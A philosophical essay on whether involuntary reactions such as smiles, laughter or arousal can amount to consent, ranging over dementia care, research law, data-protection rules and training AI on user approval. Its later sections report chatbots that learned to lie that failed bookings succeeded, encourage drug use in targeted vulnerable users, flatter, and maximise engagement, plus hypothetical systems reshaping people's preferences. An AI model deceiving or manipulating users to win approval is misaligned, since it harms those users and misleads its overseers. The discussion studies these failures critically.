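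Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) disputed Dworkin's assumption that someone in Margo's condition has only experiences to care about. She argued that a patient who can't plan or remember her life as a whole may still value things, meaning she thinks she is right to want them. One of her examples is Dr. B, a man with Alzheimer's who took part in a psychologist's research. He considered it real scientific work and looked down on the other activities at his day center as filler. Jaworska thinks carers should respect such values and help patients live by them, because patients can't work out how to do so alone.

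Jaworska comes closest to giving reactions the same authority as endorsement. If a patient can't explain her values, her pride in one activity and irritation at another may be the only signs of them. But these reactions matter because they express her values, and a burst of laughter at a bright color might not express any.

On Dresser's view, Margo's evident happiness is a strong reason to treat her pneumonia, and it is hard to see how a doctor could look at her and dismiss it. But her smile isn't consent to the antibiotics. Someone else has to take responsibility for the decision, using her reactions as evidence of what would be good for her. The woman with the phone can say what she wants, so nobody needs to decide for her.

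### Stopping and permitting

In research ethics, the reactions of people like Margo carry more weight when they are negative. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, researchers generally may not do anything to which a participant without capacity appears to object, and signs of resistance are enough to count as an objection. Under US federal rules on research with children, researchers may not treat a child's mere failure to object as agreement. These rules suggest that a reaction can be enough to stop an action but not to authorize it.

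Part of the explanation is what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a person objects, given that she winced. Let H be the harm of continuing if she does object, and C the cost of stopping if she doesn't. Stopping is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If a blood test is only for research, the participant loses almost nothing when it stops. If continuing against her will would be nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, a 10% chance that she objects is enough to justify stopping. For an operation that she needs, the ratio might be reversed, and the surgeon would have to be 90% sure that she objects before stopping.

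Researchers have no right to use a person for science unless someone has properly given permission. This, rather than the harms involved, explains why a smile can't authorize the blood test, however likely it makes it that the participant is content. When she can't give permission, researchers rely on safeguards, such as a relative's advice about what she would want. A grimace needs no authority of its own to stop them, because it casts enough doubt on that advice. A smile would have to create permission, and evidence of pleasure can't do that.

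Pain during wanted treatment is a good test of this explanation. Suppose a man asks his dentist to drill a tooth and winces when she does. He gave permission knowing that it might hurt, and his wince doesn't withdraw it. If every wince were a veto, she would have to leave the treatment unfinished. She should pause and offer more anesthetic, and continue if he tells her to. Many dentists tell patients to raise a hand if they want a break. The same pain may cause both the wince and the raised hand, but she has to stop for the hand because he is using it to tell her something.

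Bennett's screaming child is a harder case, since the child never agreed to see the doctor and can't understand why he should. Here the parent gives permission for the child's sake, and the scream is a reason to be gentle and quick. Under a similar exception in the Mental Capacity Act, researchers may continue despite signs of resistance if what they are doing is meant to protect the participant from harm or to reduce pain. So the asymmetry is strongest when an action mainly benefits someone else, and much weaker when the action is for the distressed person's own good.

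What counts as stopping also matters. If a carer takes Margo's paints away and she cries, her distress is an objection to the interruption. A rule of always stopping when in doubt would not help carers, because they could describe either choice as stopping something.

Skipping a clip does little harm, so designers can reasonably have a feed skip one, or check with the viewer, when the viewer winces. But if they stopped a video at every sign of distress, a man who cries throughout a famine documentary could never finish it. Like a dental patient, he can say when he has had enough.

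## Whether a reaction can count as consent

A person who consents to something makes it permissible when it would otherwise wrong her. A man who cuts his neighbor's hedge without asking wrongs her, even if he cuts it well. If she has told him to go ahead, he does her a favor. Approval alone doesn't give him permission, since she may admire how he trims hedges and still want him to leave hers alone.

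Consent matters when a company wants to do something a user could fairly complain about, such as filming her face, working out what she feels, or sending her cruel jokes after she has asked it not to. Much of what a feed does, such as suggesting a gardening clip, needs no consent because it wrongs nobody.

### What consenting takes

Philosophers disagree about whether a mental attitude is enough for consent or whether consent also requires outward behavior (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). On the mental-state view, which Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander have defended, the right kind of mental act is both necessary and sufficient (*Permissive consent*). Suppose the neighbor sees the man come out with his shears and decides that he may cut the hedge, but she is on the phone and says nothing. On this view, he now has her consent. If he starts cutting, he takes a risk because he can't know what she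 decided, but he doesn't wrong her.

On the communicative view, he wrongs her. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, holds that "a communicative act must have occurred" before anything changes morally between two people. This fits the purpose of consent, which is to let other people know what they may do. The mental-state view also has something in its favor, because it would be odd for the neighbor to complain that the man did exactly what she had decided he could do.

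Suppose she smiles when she sees the shears. On the mental-state view, the smile isn't consent, because being pleased is different from deciding to allow something. She might be pleased at the thought of a tidy hedge and then remember the birds nesting in it. If she has already decided, her smile may be evidence of the decision, but only the decision gives him permission. The woman with the phone hadn't decided anything when she laughed at the cruel joke, so her laugh wasn't evidence of consent.

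On the communicative view, the smile isn't consent because she wasn't telling him anything. Consent doesn't require words, and *Permissive consent* holds that many kinds of behavior can express it. A patient who rolls up her sleeve and holds out her arm to a nurse with a vaccine has consented, because she intends the nurse to see the gesture and understand it. Grice distinguishes meaning something in this way from merely revealing it. If a spasm had moved her arm into the same position, she would not have consented.

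Some philosophers think that behavior other people reasonably take for consent usually counts as consent, even if the person didn't intend it, because people have to be able to rely on what they see. On this view, a man who raises his paddle at an auction to wave to a friend may have to buy the item. The example doesn't extend easily to involuntary laughter, because the man knew what a raised paddle meant and could have kept his hand down. A decent auctioneer wouldn't hold him to a bid he made during a seizure. A company could warn its users that it will count laughter as agreement, but the warning wouldn't give them control over when they laugh.

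### Arousal without consent

Research on sexual arousal provides the clearest evidence that a bodily response isn't consent. *Agreement of Self-Reported and Genital Measures of Sexual Arousal in Men and Women* (2010), by Meredith Chivers and colleagues, pooled 132 laboratory studies with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. The experimenters measured participants' genital responses, usually to sexual material, and asked how aroused they felt. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. Squaring these figures shows that physical response accounted for about 44% of the variation in reported arousal among men and about 7% among women. The difference between the sexes depended partly on how varied the material was and on when the experimenters asked.

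These correlations are between a physical response and a feeling, and neither is consent. A person can feel aroused and not want sex, or want it and still refuse, perhaps because of a promise to someone else. Even if the physical response matched the feeling perfectly, it would not show what the person had agreed to.

In their 2004 review, *Sexual Arousal and Orgasm in Subjects Who Experience Forced or Non-Consensual Sexual Stimulation*, Roy Levin and Willy van Berlo concluded that both women and men can become aroused, and even have an orgasm, during stimulation they did not consent to. They therefore wrote that a defendant's argument that such a response proves consent has "no intrinsic validity." Their review can't establish how often this happens, but the argument fails if it happens at all. Assault survivors are sometimes ashamed of how their bodies responded, and treating that response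 as proof that their refusal was insincere adds to the harm.

A feed that shows someone a cruel joke does nothing comparable to an assault, but the two cases share an inference from "her body responded" to "she agreed." If this inference fails for a response as strong and specific as sexual arousal, anyone who relies on it for a laugh or a widened pupil needs to explain why it would work there. Even if a laugh, unlike a reflex, involves an appraisal of the joke, finding something funny isn't agreeing to anything.

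### Permission to record and permission to act

A user who lets an app use her camera might be allowing the company only to record her reactions, or also to act on them as approval. A patient who lets a hospital monitor her heart while a surgeon describes an operation hasn't agreed that a steady pulse counts as consent to the operation. Companies can easily blur the difference with a sentence such as "we use your reactions to improve your experience", which seems to cover both.

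She can give the second permission in advance, within limits. For example, she might tell the feed, "For the next hour, keep showing me whatever makes me laugh." The company would then have her consent to use her laughs to choose what she sees. That consent comes from her instruction, and her laughs only determine how the instruction applies. If she cancels the instruction, laughing later does not renew it.

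How much an instruction covers depends on what the person understood when she gave it. Someone who asks for whatever makes her laugh is probably picturing comedy she likes, not cruelty, even if cruelty turns out to make her laugh most. Similarly, a patient who consents to surgery on her knee hasn't consented to surgery on her hip, even if the surgeon finds that the hip is in worse shape. A clause in an app's terms of service is an even weaker basis for consent, because few people read the terms and nobody can foresee what a model will be able to infer from a face next year.

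General consent in advance can cover the second permission if the user can picture what she is agreeing to and can easily withdraw her consent, but it can't cover everything the system might later learn to do with her reactions.

A company that presumes consent instead of asking for it has little evidence that people would say yes. Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* cites two polls from 2019. Only 15% of Americans thought it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, and 54% thought it unacceptable. In the UK, 4% approved of employers analyzing job candidates' faces for personality and mood. Greene notes that some of the Americans may have been objecting to being identified rather than to having their reactions read. The polls are also seven years old, and people may feel differently about an entertainment app on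 their own phones. But a company that wants to presume consent should have to show that most of its users would give it.

### When telling people changes the reaction

Someone can consent only to what she knows about, and telling her may change how she reacts. Cui and colleagues faced this problem when they filmed people watching a badly driven bus in a game. The viewers had consented to the study and knew about the camera, but the researchers didn't mention training a system, because they wanted to minimize reactions aimed at influencing the bus. They debriefed everyone at the end. During the game, then, the viewers couldn't have consented to having their reactions used for training.

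In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a software agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario. The visitors pressed keys to reward or punish the agent's actions. The researchers told some of them that the agent would also learn from their faces, with happy expressions counting as rewards and sad ones as punishments.

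The people who heard this tended to exaggerate their expressions. Using data from 498 participants, the researchers trained a model to predict from people's faces whether the feedback they were giving by keypress was positive or negative. The model was more accurate for those who had been told that their expressions would count. Competition between trainers also made their faces more expressive. But the agent learned only from the keypresses, because the researchers couldn't process faces accurately enough in real time in a museum. So even these participants wrongly believed that their expressions would be used, the reverse of the bus viewers' mistake.

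Telling people that the agent would learn from their reactions turned those reactions at least partly into messages. By Grice's test, a visitor who grins so that the agent will learn from it means something by the grin, provided she expects the system to treat it as an instruction. The engineer gets fewer unguarded reactions as a result, but if the aim was to find out how the visitor wants the agent to play, a deliberate grin is easier to interpret and closer to endorsement.

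The loss from ignoring involuntary reactions matters more when people have a reason to hide the truth or may not know it themselves. A tired driver may insist that she is fine, but her drooping eyelids are useful evidence because she isn't faking them. However, someone who knows that a camera is scoring her smiles may feel that she has to manage her face all evening, whereas pressing a button takes a second.

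A short museum session can't show how long people would keep exaggerating their reactions. A user who turned on an app's camera in January may have forgotten about it by March, and her reactions would then be spontaneous again. Forgetting doesn't cancel her permission, but a company that depends on it has a motive to make the camera inconspicuous. Reminders would keep her consent informed, but they could also make her start exaggerating again.

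Researchers can partly solve the problem by asking for the two permissions at different times. They could ask people to agree to be recorded before knowing why, then explain the purpose and delete the recordings of anyone who objects before training begins. This would work for the people whose faces Cui and colleagues used as training data, but not for a system that learns on the spot, because it would have acted on the reactions before anyone explained the purpose. It also wouldn't work well a second time with the same person.

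### Control over one's own expressions

Even well-informed consent may have limits. Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy* that people need to keep some control over how easily others can read their feelings, and that one person's consent can't always justify taking that control away.

Prégent's argument depends on the difference between losing control of one piece of private information and losing the ability to control any of it. She imagines a man called Daniel whispering a secret to a friend in a café. The friend repeats it too loudly and a stranger overhears. Daniel has lost control of that secret, but he can still lower his voice or move to another table. On another visit, an employee drugs his drink and he blurts out private things, unable to control what he reveals. An ordinary blush is like the overheard secret, because the person who blushes can still explain it or laugh it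 off. Prégent thinks software that could accurately read everyone's emotions all the time would be more like the drug.

Prégent allows that consent might justify a limited disclosure, such as emotion analysis during a brief airport security check, where travelers aren't trying to build a relationship with the officer. She contrasts this with Alfred, who wears glasses and a watch that monitor his stress. At dinner with close friends, his phone shows the words "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two other guests see it. In Prégent's view, Alfred gave up his ability to keep any feeling to himself when he chose to wear the devices, which goes further than agreeing to reveal a particular feeling to particular people. The dinner depended on people having that ability, so the damage extends to his friends, and his consent alone can't justify it.

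A person can hide what she feels and still be sincere. In her earlier chapter on emotion recognition, Prégent gives the example of someone who apologizes, determined to make amends, while she is still irritated. If the listener's device labels her "irritated," the apology may fail even though she meant it. On Prégent's account, its sincerity depends mainly on whether she endorses what she expresses and acts on it over time, and much less on what she feels at that moment. Engineers tend to prefer spontaneous expressions to deliberate ones because the spontaneous ones often track inner states more accurately, but detecting her irritation more accurately is a poor way to find out whether she is sorry.

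The same reasoning applies if the woman presses "not interested" while she is still smiling at the joke. She has taken a position, even though she is still amused. If the system treats her smile as overriding the button press, she can't take a position until she stops finding the joke funny.

Prégent's argument about consent is less convincing for a feed that someone watches alone. Her examples assume perfectly accurate technology, and most of the harm in them comes from other people seeing the results. An app that privately learns from a woman's laughter doesn't embarrass anyone in front of others, so her informed consent may well be enough to justify recording it. The argument is stronger for glasses and household robots, because their cameras also record people who never agreed to it.

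In *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, Bryant and Howard compare four ways robot designers can respond.

| Approach | What the robot does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical non-use | Doesn't analyze expressions at all | People may find it socially inept, and it loses useful applications |
| Visible cue perception | Registers a smile without inferring happiness | It can misread the cue or use it as a stand-in for mood |
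| Necessary informed consent | Analyzes expressions only after the user opts in | It has to keep the permission up to date as situations change |
| Contextual appropriateness | Follows rules that experts set for each setting, without asking each time | It needs constant oversight and remains mostly an aspiration |

In their comparison of privacy risks, they rate informed consent as low risk for invasion of privacy, misuse of data and mismanagement of consent, and medium risk for bias, since a user's permission doesn't make the software fairer. These ratings are their judgments, not measurements. The low rating for mismanagement of consent assumes that the robot obtains permission and respects it, which is the hard part.

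Only non-use rules out treating a smile as approval. Under informed consent, a user might let a robot read her face during a therapy session, one of Bryant and Howard's examples, without agreeing that her smile should decide what the robot does next. A robot rewarded for every smile could satisfy visible cue perception because it wouldn't be inferring happiness, but it would be treating smiles as approval more crudely than a robot that tried to work out what each one meant.

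### What the law requires

Legal definitions of consent leave little room for involuntary reactions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its explanatory recitals add that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count. In its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a website had not obtained valid consent to cookies through a pre-ticked box. A laugh isn't an affirmative action that signifies agreement, and letting an autoplaying clip run is inactivity.

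Under privacy statutes in California and Colorado, hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of content does not count as consent, and neither does accepting broad terms of use. Recommender engineers collect these same reactions to content.

However, these rules govern consent to the use of personal data, and companies don't always need that consent. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes rely on other grounds, such as its legitimate interests, if the user's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The company running a feed may therefore be able to use the woman's forty seconds of viewing lawfully, even though her viewing wasn't consent.

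Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent, which makes sense because an employee may not feel free to refuse her boss. The Act gives satisfaction as an example of an emotion, so a European company would probably break the rule if it trained a chatbot by recording its employees' faces or brain activity to infer how satisfied they were with the chatbot's answers, even if every employee had volunteered.

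Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition, but since August 2026, organizations that use it have had to inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some criminal investigations. The researchers in the bus experiment did not disclose its purpose, but a company could not easily do the same with a commercial product. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

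The rules also have gaps. Prégent points out that the workplace ban covers inferring an emotion but not merely detecting an expression. She cites researcher Andrew McStay's warning that a call-center manager could arguably discipline a worker for sounding grumpy, as long as the software never infers that the worker is grumpy. It is similarly unclear whether the rules cover a system like Cui and colleagues' network, which mapped facial movements directly to reward values without naming an emotion. A regulator could treat a reward estimated from someone's face as an estimate of satisfaction, which seems the better reading, but a developer could argue that the system recognizes no emotions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to ordinary clicks and dwell time.

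Prégent also worries that the case for the Act's limits could weaken as the technology improves, because the Act justifies them mainly by the unreliability of current systems. Georgios Bouchagiar, whose paper PYMNTS summarizes, is concerned about police using AI to infer emotional states that other people can't see or that the person isn't yet conscious of. He argues that the Act provides less protection than the European Parliament had envisioned.

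Several US states, including California, Colorado, Montana and Connecticut, have passed laws on neural data. California treats data from measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system as sensitive, but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. An EEG recording of a woman hearing a joke would therefore qualify, but a video of her laughing would not. California lets consumers limit how companies use sensitive data. Colorado requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, but counts neural data as sensitive only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. The consent requirement might therefore not apply to a company that used brain signals only to judge whether people liked an answer.

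Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. Emotiv argued that it could keep anonymized data for research. The court held that research required its own specific consent, which Girardi had not given by becoming a customer. It thus treated permission to record brain data as separate from permission for a later use.

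UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and covers non-neural data that can reveal mental states. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and recommends that governments regulate products that could foster addiction.

Regulators and courts have also begun to examine designs that hold people's attention. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode." The following month, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted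 to their platforms as a child. Neither finding was about consent, but both make it harder for a company to argue that long sessions show its users are satisfied.

A Dutch case dealt more directly with the conflict between what people choose and what they go on doing. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands an easy way to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to keep that choice in place. The apps had been returning people to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app.

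## What happens when a system learns to produce the reaction

Training a system on a reaction makes the reaction weaker evidence that the person benefited, because the system learns to do whatever produces the reaction, whether or not that benefits the person. AI researchers were arguing about this years before any company trained a chatbot on its users' approval.

### Smiles as a goal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He doubted that laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots would work, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He suggested giving machines something like love instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then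 build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

Hibbard himself saw the danger that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since that would raise the average. He wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

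Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised a different danger in a 2006 draft of a book chapter. He suggested that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if its reward counted them as smiles. In an email that June, Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any person does and would not mistake a tiny picture for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory because they require a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

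In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that a system can learn to tell two things apart without learning the distinction people wanted. He repeats a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified every photograph they had held back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Sorting by weather and sorting by tanks gave the same results on their photographs, so nothing in the images showed which rule they had in mind.

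Photographs of smiles and frowns likewise fit both the rule "a happy person's smile" and the rule "anything with this curved shape." Engineers could add microscopic smiley faces to the training data as counterexamples, but only if they thought of them. In another email, Yudkowsky argued that engineers couldn't count on correcting the mistake later. A weak machine can't make the tiny faces, so nobody gets the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, its trainers' frowns count for very little against the vast number of tiny smiles it can produce.

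Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as they do if its reward depended on agreeing with them. He had already revised his proposal in a similar way in 2004. The machine would keep learning from people's agreement what counts as happiness, and that learned idea of happiness would determine the reward for everything else it did. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine might now make tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

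The dispute conflates whether the machine would learn the right concept with whether happiness would be the right goal. Hibbard's optimism about the concept has held up fairly well. Today's AI systems can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But the program that calculates the reward may be much cruder than the system it trains. A chatbot could explain the difference correctly even while its developers trained it with camera software that gives a drawn smile the same score as a happy person's.

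Even if a system identified smiles correctly, producing them might be the wrong goal. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to behave as intended. Once it is powerful enough, it wires their faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that rewarding a machine for happiness itself, rather than for facial expressions, would fail too. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard adds that this makes the argument about smiley faces moot. The machine would not have misclassified anything, because the modified people really would be satisfied. A strict hedonist might not object, but anyone who thinks people's own judgment matters would ask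 whether those people had agreed to the change.

### Selecting for a high score

A feed that can't change anyone still has a milder version of the problem. Suppose it gives each clip a reaction score S based on how much viewers laugh:

S = B + U

B is how much the clip benefits the viewer, and U is everything else that affects the score, such as a laugh track or an awkward moment that makes people giggle. Let B and U be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, so that zero stands for an average clip. If the feed picks a clip with a score of s, its expected benefit is

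E[B | S = s] = s × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(U))

The fraction is the benefit's share of the variance in scores. If B and U have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a clip that scores 10 has an expected benefit of 5. If U has nine times the variance of B, the fraction is one tenth, and the same clip has an expected benefit of 1.

The next table shows what happens when the feed picks the highest-scoring clip out of 10 or 1,000, with the variance of B set to 1.

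| | Equal variances | U has nine times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10: average score | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Best of 10: expected benefit | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Best of 1,000: average score | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Best of 1,000: expected benefit | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 clips to choose from, the feed with the noisier signal scores more than twice as high as the other but does the viewer less than half as much good, so an engineer who compared the feeds by score would pick the worse one.

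In both columns, though, the benefit rises as the feed selects from more clips, so a poor signal is wasteful but not harmful. That depends on the assumptions. Suppose shocking clips get nervous laughs and also upset people, so that B and U have a covariance of −2, with variances of 1 and 9 as before. The fraction becomes

(Var(B) + Cov(B, U)) / (Var(B) + Var(U) + 2Cov(B, U)) = (1 − 2) / (1 + 9 − 4) = −1/6

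A clip that scores 6 now has an expected benefit of −1, and viewers would be better off if the feed chose at random. Normal distributions also make extreme scores very rare. If a single clip caused the camera to record constant laughter by mistake, the feed would pick it every time, regardless of its effect on the viewer.

The formula also leaves out the possibility, which Hibbard came to worry about, that the system can act on the person to raise the score. The feed in this example only chooses among existing clips, and its viewers don't change. A chatbot writes its own answers and may talk to the same person every day. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between useful answers, which raise the score by 1 per unit, and flattery, which raises it by 3 per unit. Training for the highest score will push all ten units into flattery, producing a score of 30 and no benefit to the user,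 even if useful answers and high scores were correlated before training.

### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for users' approval would produce this kind of behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that initially behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot to respond more as it had in the best-rated ones and less as it had in the worst-rated ones.

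In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave good ratings when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even offer practical advice.

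A chatbot predictably learns to encourage harm when every user rewards it for doing so. The researchers therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to encourage harm with those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could recognize the 2% from background descriptions, which implied, for example, that they were gullible or too dependent on their therapist. The result also held in a further test without such descriptions.

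Average measurements would miss such behavior. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Mixing in examples from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, improved the model's scores on the safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting the model replaced its lies with subtler discouragement, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

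The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify people who give feedback like this, even if they are rare. Since the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real people do so. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. By the same reasoning, a user whose face and viewing habits a system has recorded for months would be easier for it to target.

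A system can learn to game deliberate approval, such as a thumbs-up, as well as involuntary reactions. A traveler who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist hasn't endorsed what the chatbot did, because she is mistaken about what it did. A man who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot for encouraging him to take drugs knows roughly what he is approving, so he has endorsed the advice. But his endorsement may not be reflective, since he might withdraw it after thinking it over or living with the results.

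### A sycophantic update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case from a real product. The company used users' ratings both to train the new model and to check it. OpenAI reports that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The company's other tests generally looked good too, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

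A trial that measures users' approval can't show that a model has learned to win approval it doesn't deserve. The expert testers were better placed to notice because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behavior as well as by whether people enjoyed talking to it.

OpenAI combined several changes in the update, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear. The company still finds ratings useful, particularly a thumbs-down, which usually means something went wrong. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A person can say whether she likes a reply as soon as she reads it, before she can know whether the impulsive decision it encouraged was a good one.

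### Chatting for longer

Some companies intentionally train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each on users for a week. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and 19.4% in how much people used them if they did so at all (depth).

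The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained raters would find more engaging. The team also trained models to predict user behavior, such as whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions closely matched the raters' preferences, but the team found them unsuitable for direct optimization. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so training for thumbs-up could teach the model to flatter. Users also often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the predictions favored long answers over clarifying questions. The team used the predictions only to help select training examples.

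The main reward also became unreliable when the team optimized it too hard. On user conversations, the reward model rated version 12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The replies had also become crowded with emoji. Meta now aims to keep these win rates below 65%.

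This safeguard keeps errors in predicting engagement from reducing engagement. It wouldn't detect a character that kept people chatting for longer than they would want on reflection, because longer chats would count as success in the tests. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The characters may have become better company or more flattering, and a week of engagement data can't show which.

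Evidence about whether long conversations are good for people comes mainly from studies of another chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes two studies by the company and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, OpenAI used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed users. In the second, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, participants who used it longer each day tended to report more loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

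The researchers couldn't determine whether heavy use caused these problems, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Outcomes also varied with the type of conversation. Participants who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who had impersonal ones, but at moderate levels of use they were less dependent on the chatbot. Brief use of voice conversations was associated with better well-being, and long daily use with worse outcomes.

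Both explanations of the link with loneliness are reasons not to use time as a reward. If heavy use makes people lonely, rewarding time rewards the system for harming them. If loneliness leads to heavy use, a system trained on time learns disproportionately from lonely people, and it learns what keeps them talking whether or not it helps them. The first study also found that emotional conversations were rare overall and made up a large share of use for only a small group of heavy users. An average over all users could hide what was happening to this group, as it could for the 2% of users who were susceptible in the simulated therapy.

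### Changing the person who judges

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a general form of the error that Hibbard found in his own proposal. They model a person whose way of evaluating things can change, including in response to the system's actions. Engineers usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same while a system learns to satisfy them.

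One example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him any. He now rates being shown one at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as they occur gets −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each one after that, so its total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time implicitly add up evaluations this way, because each click counts as approval from the user as he is when he clicks.

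Planning only one step ahead would spare Bob, but a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, because the user loses trust only later. Designers can also change whose evaluation counts. The paper compares eight ways of doing this, and the table applies five of them to Bob.

| Whose evaluation counts | Argument for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | He is the one having the experience | The system converts him to get better evaluations later |
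| Bob's at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | The system may do anything to him that he will approve of afterward |
| Bob's at the start | Changing his mind shouldn't earn any reward | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| That of an ideal Bob | Some of his preferences may be better than others | Someone has to decide which Bob is ideal |
| Every possible Bob's | No version of him should end up worse off | The system may have to leave him alone completely |

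Relying on a person's starting preferences can also lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and they chose the numbers themselves, so the paper doesn't show how often real systems face such conflicts. But the conflicts remain even though the paper assumes that designers know exactly what every version of the person prefers, so designers with a perfect brain scanner still wouldn't know which version of Bob to satisfy.

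### Whether reflective endorsement escapes the problem

Reflective endorsement seems to avoid this problem, because it depends on what a person would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant information. A system can't meet that standard by making someone smile or by deceiving them. The imaginary booking fails the test, however pleased the traveler is with it, because she would withdraw her thumbs-up if she learned about the error.

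But engineers can't train a system directly on what she would approve of. They need a measurement, such as the answers she gives after thinking or a model's prediction of those answers, and a system can learn to exploit the errors in either. Her considered answers probably track what is good for her more closely than her laughs do. In the formula, U then accounts for less of the variance, so selection does more good, but a system could still learn to raise the score by increasing U.

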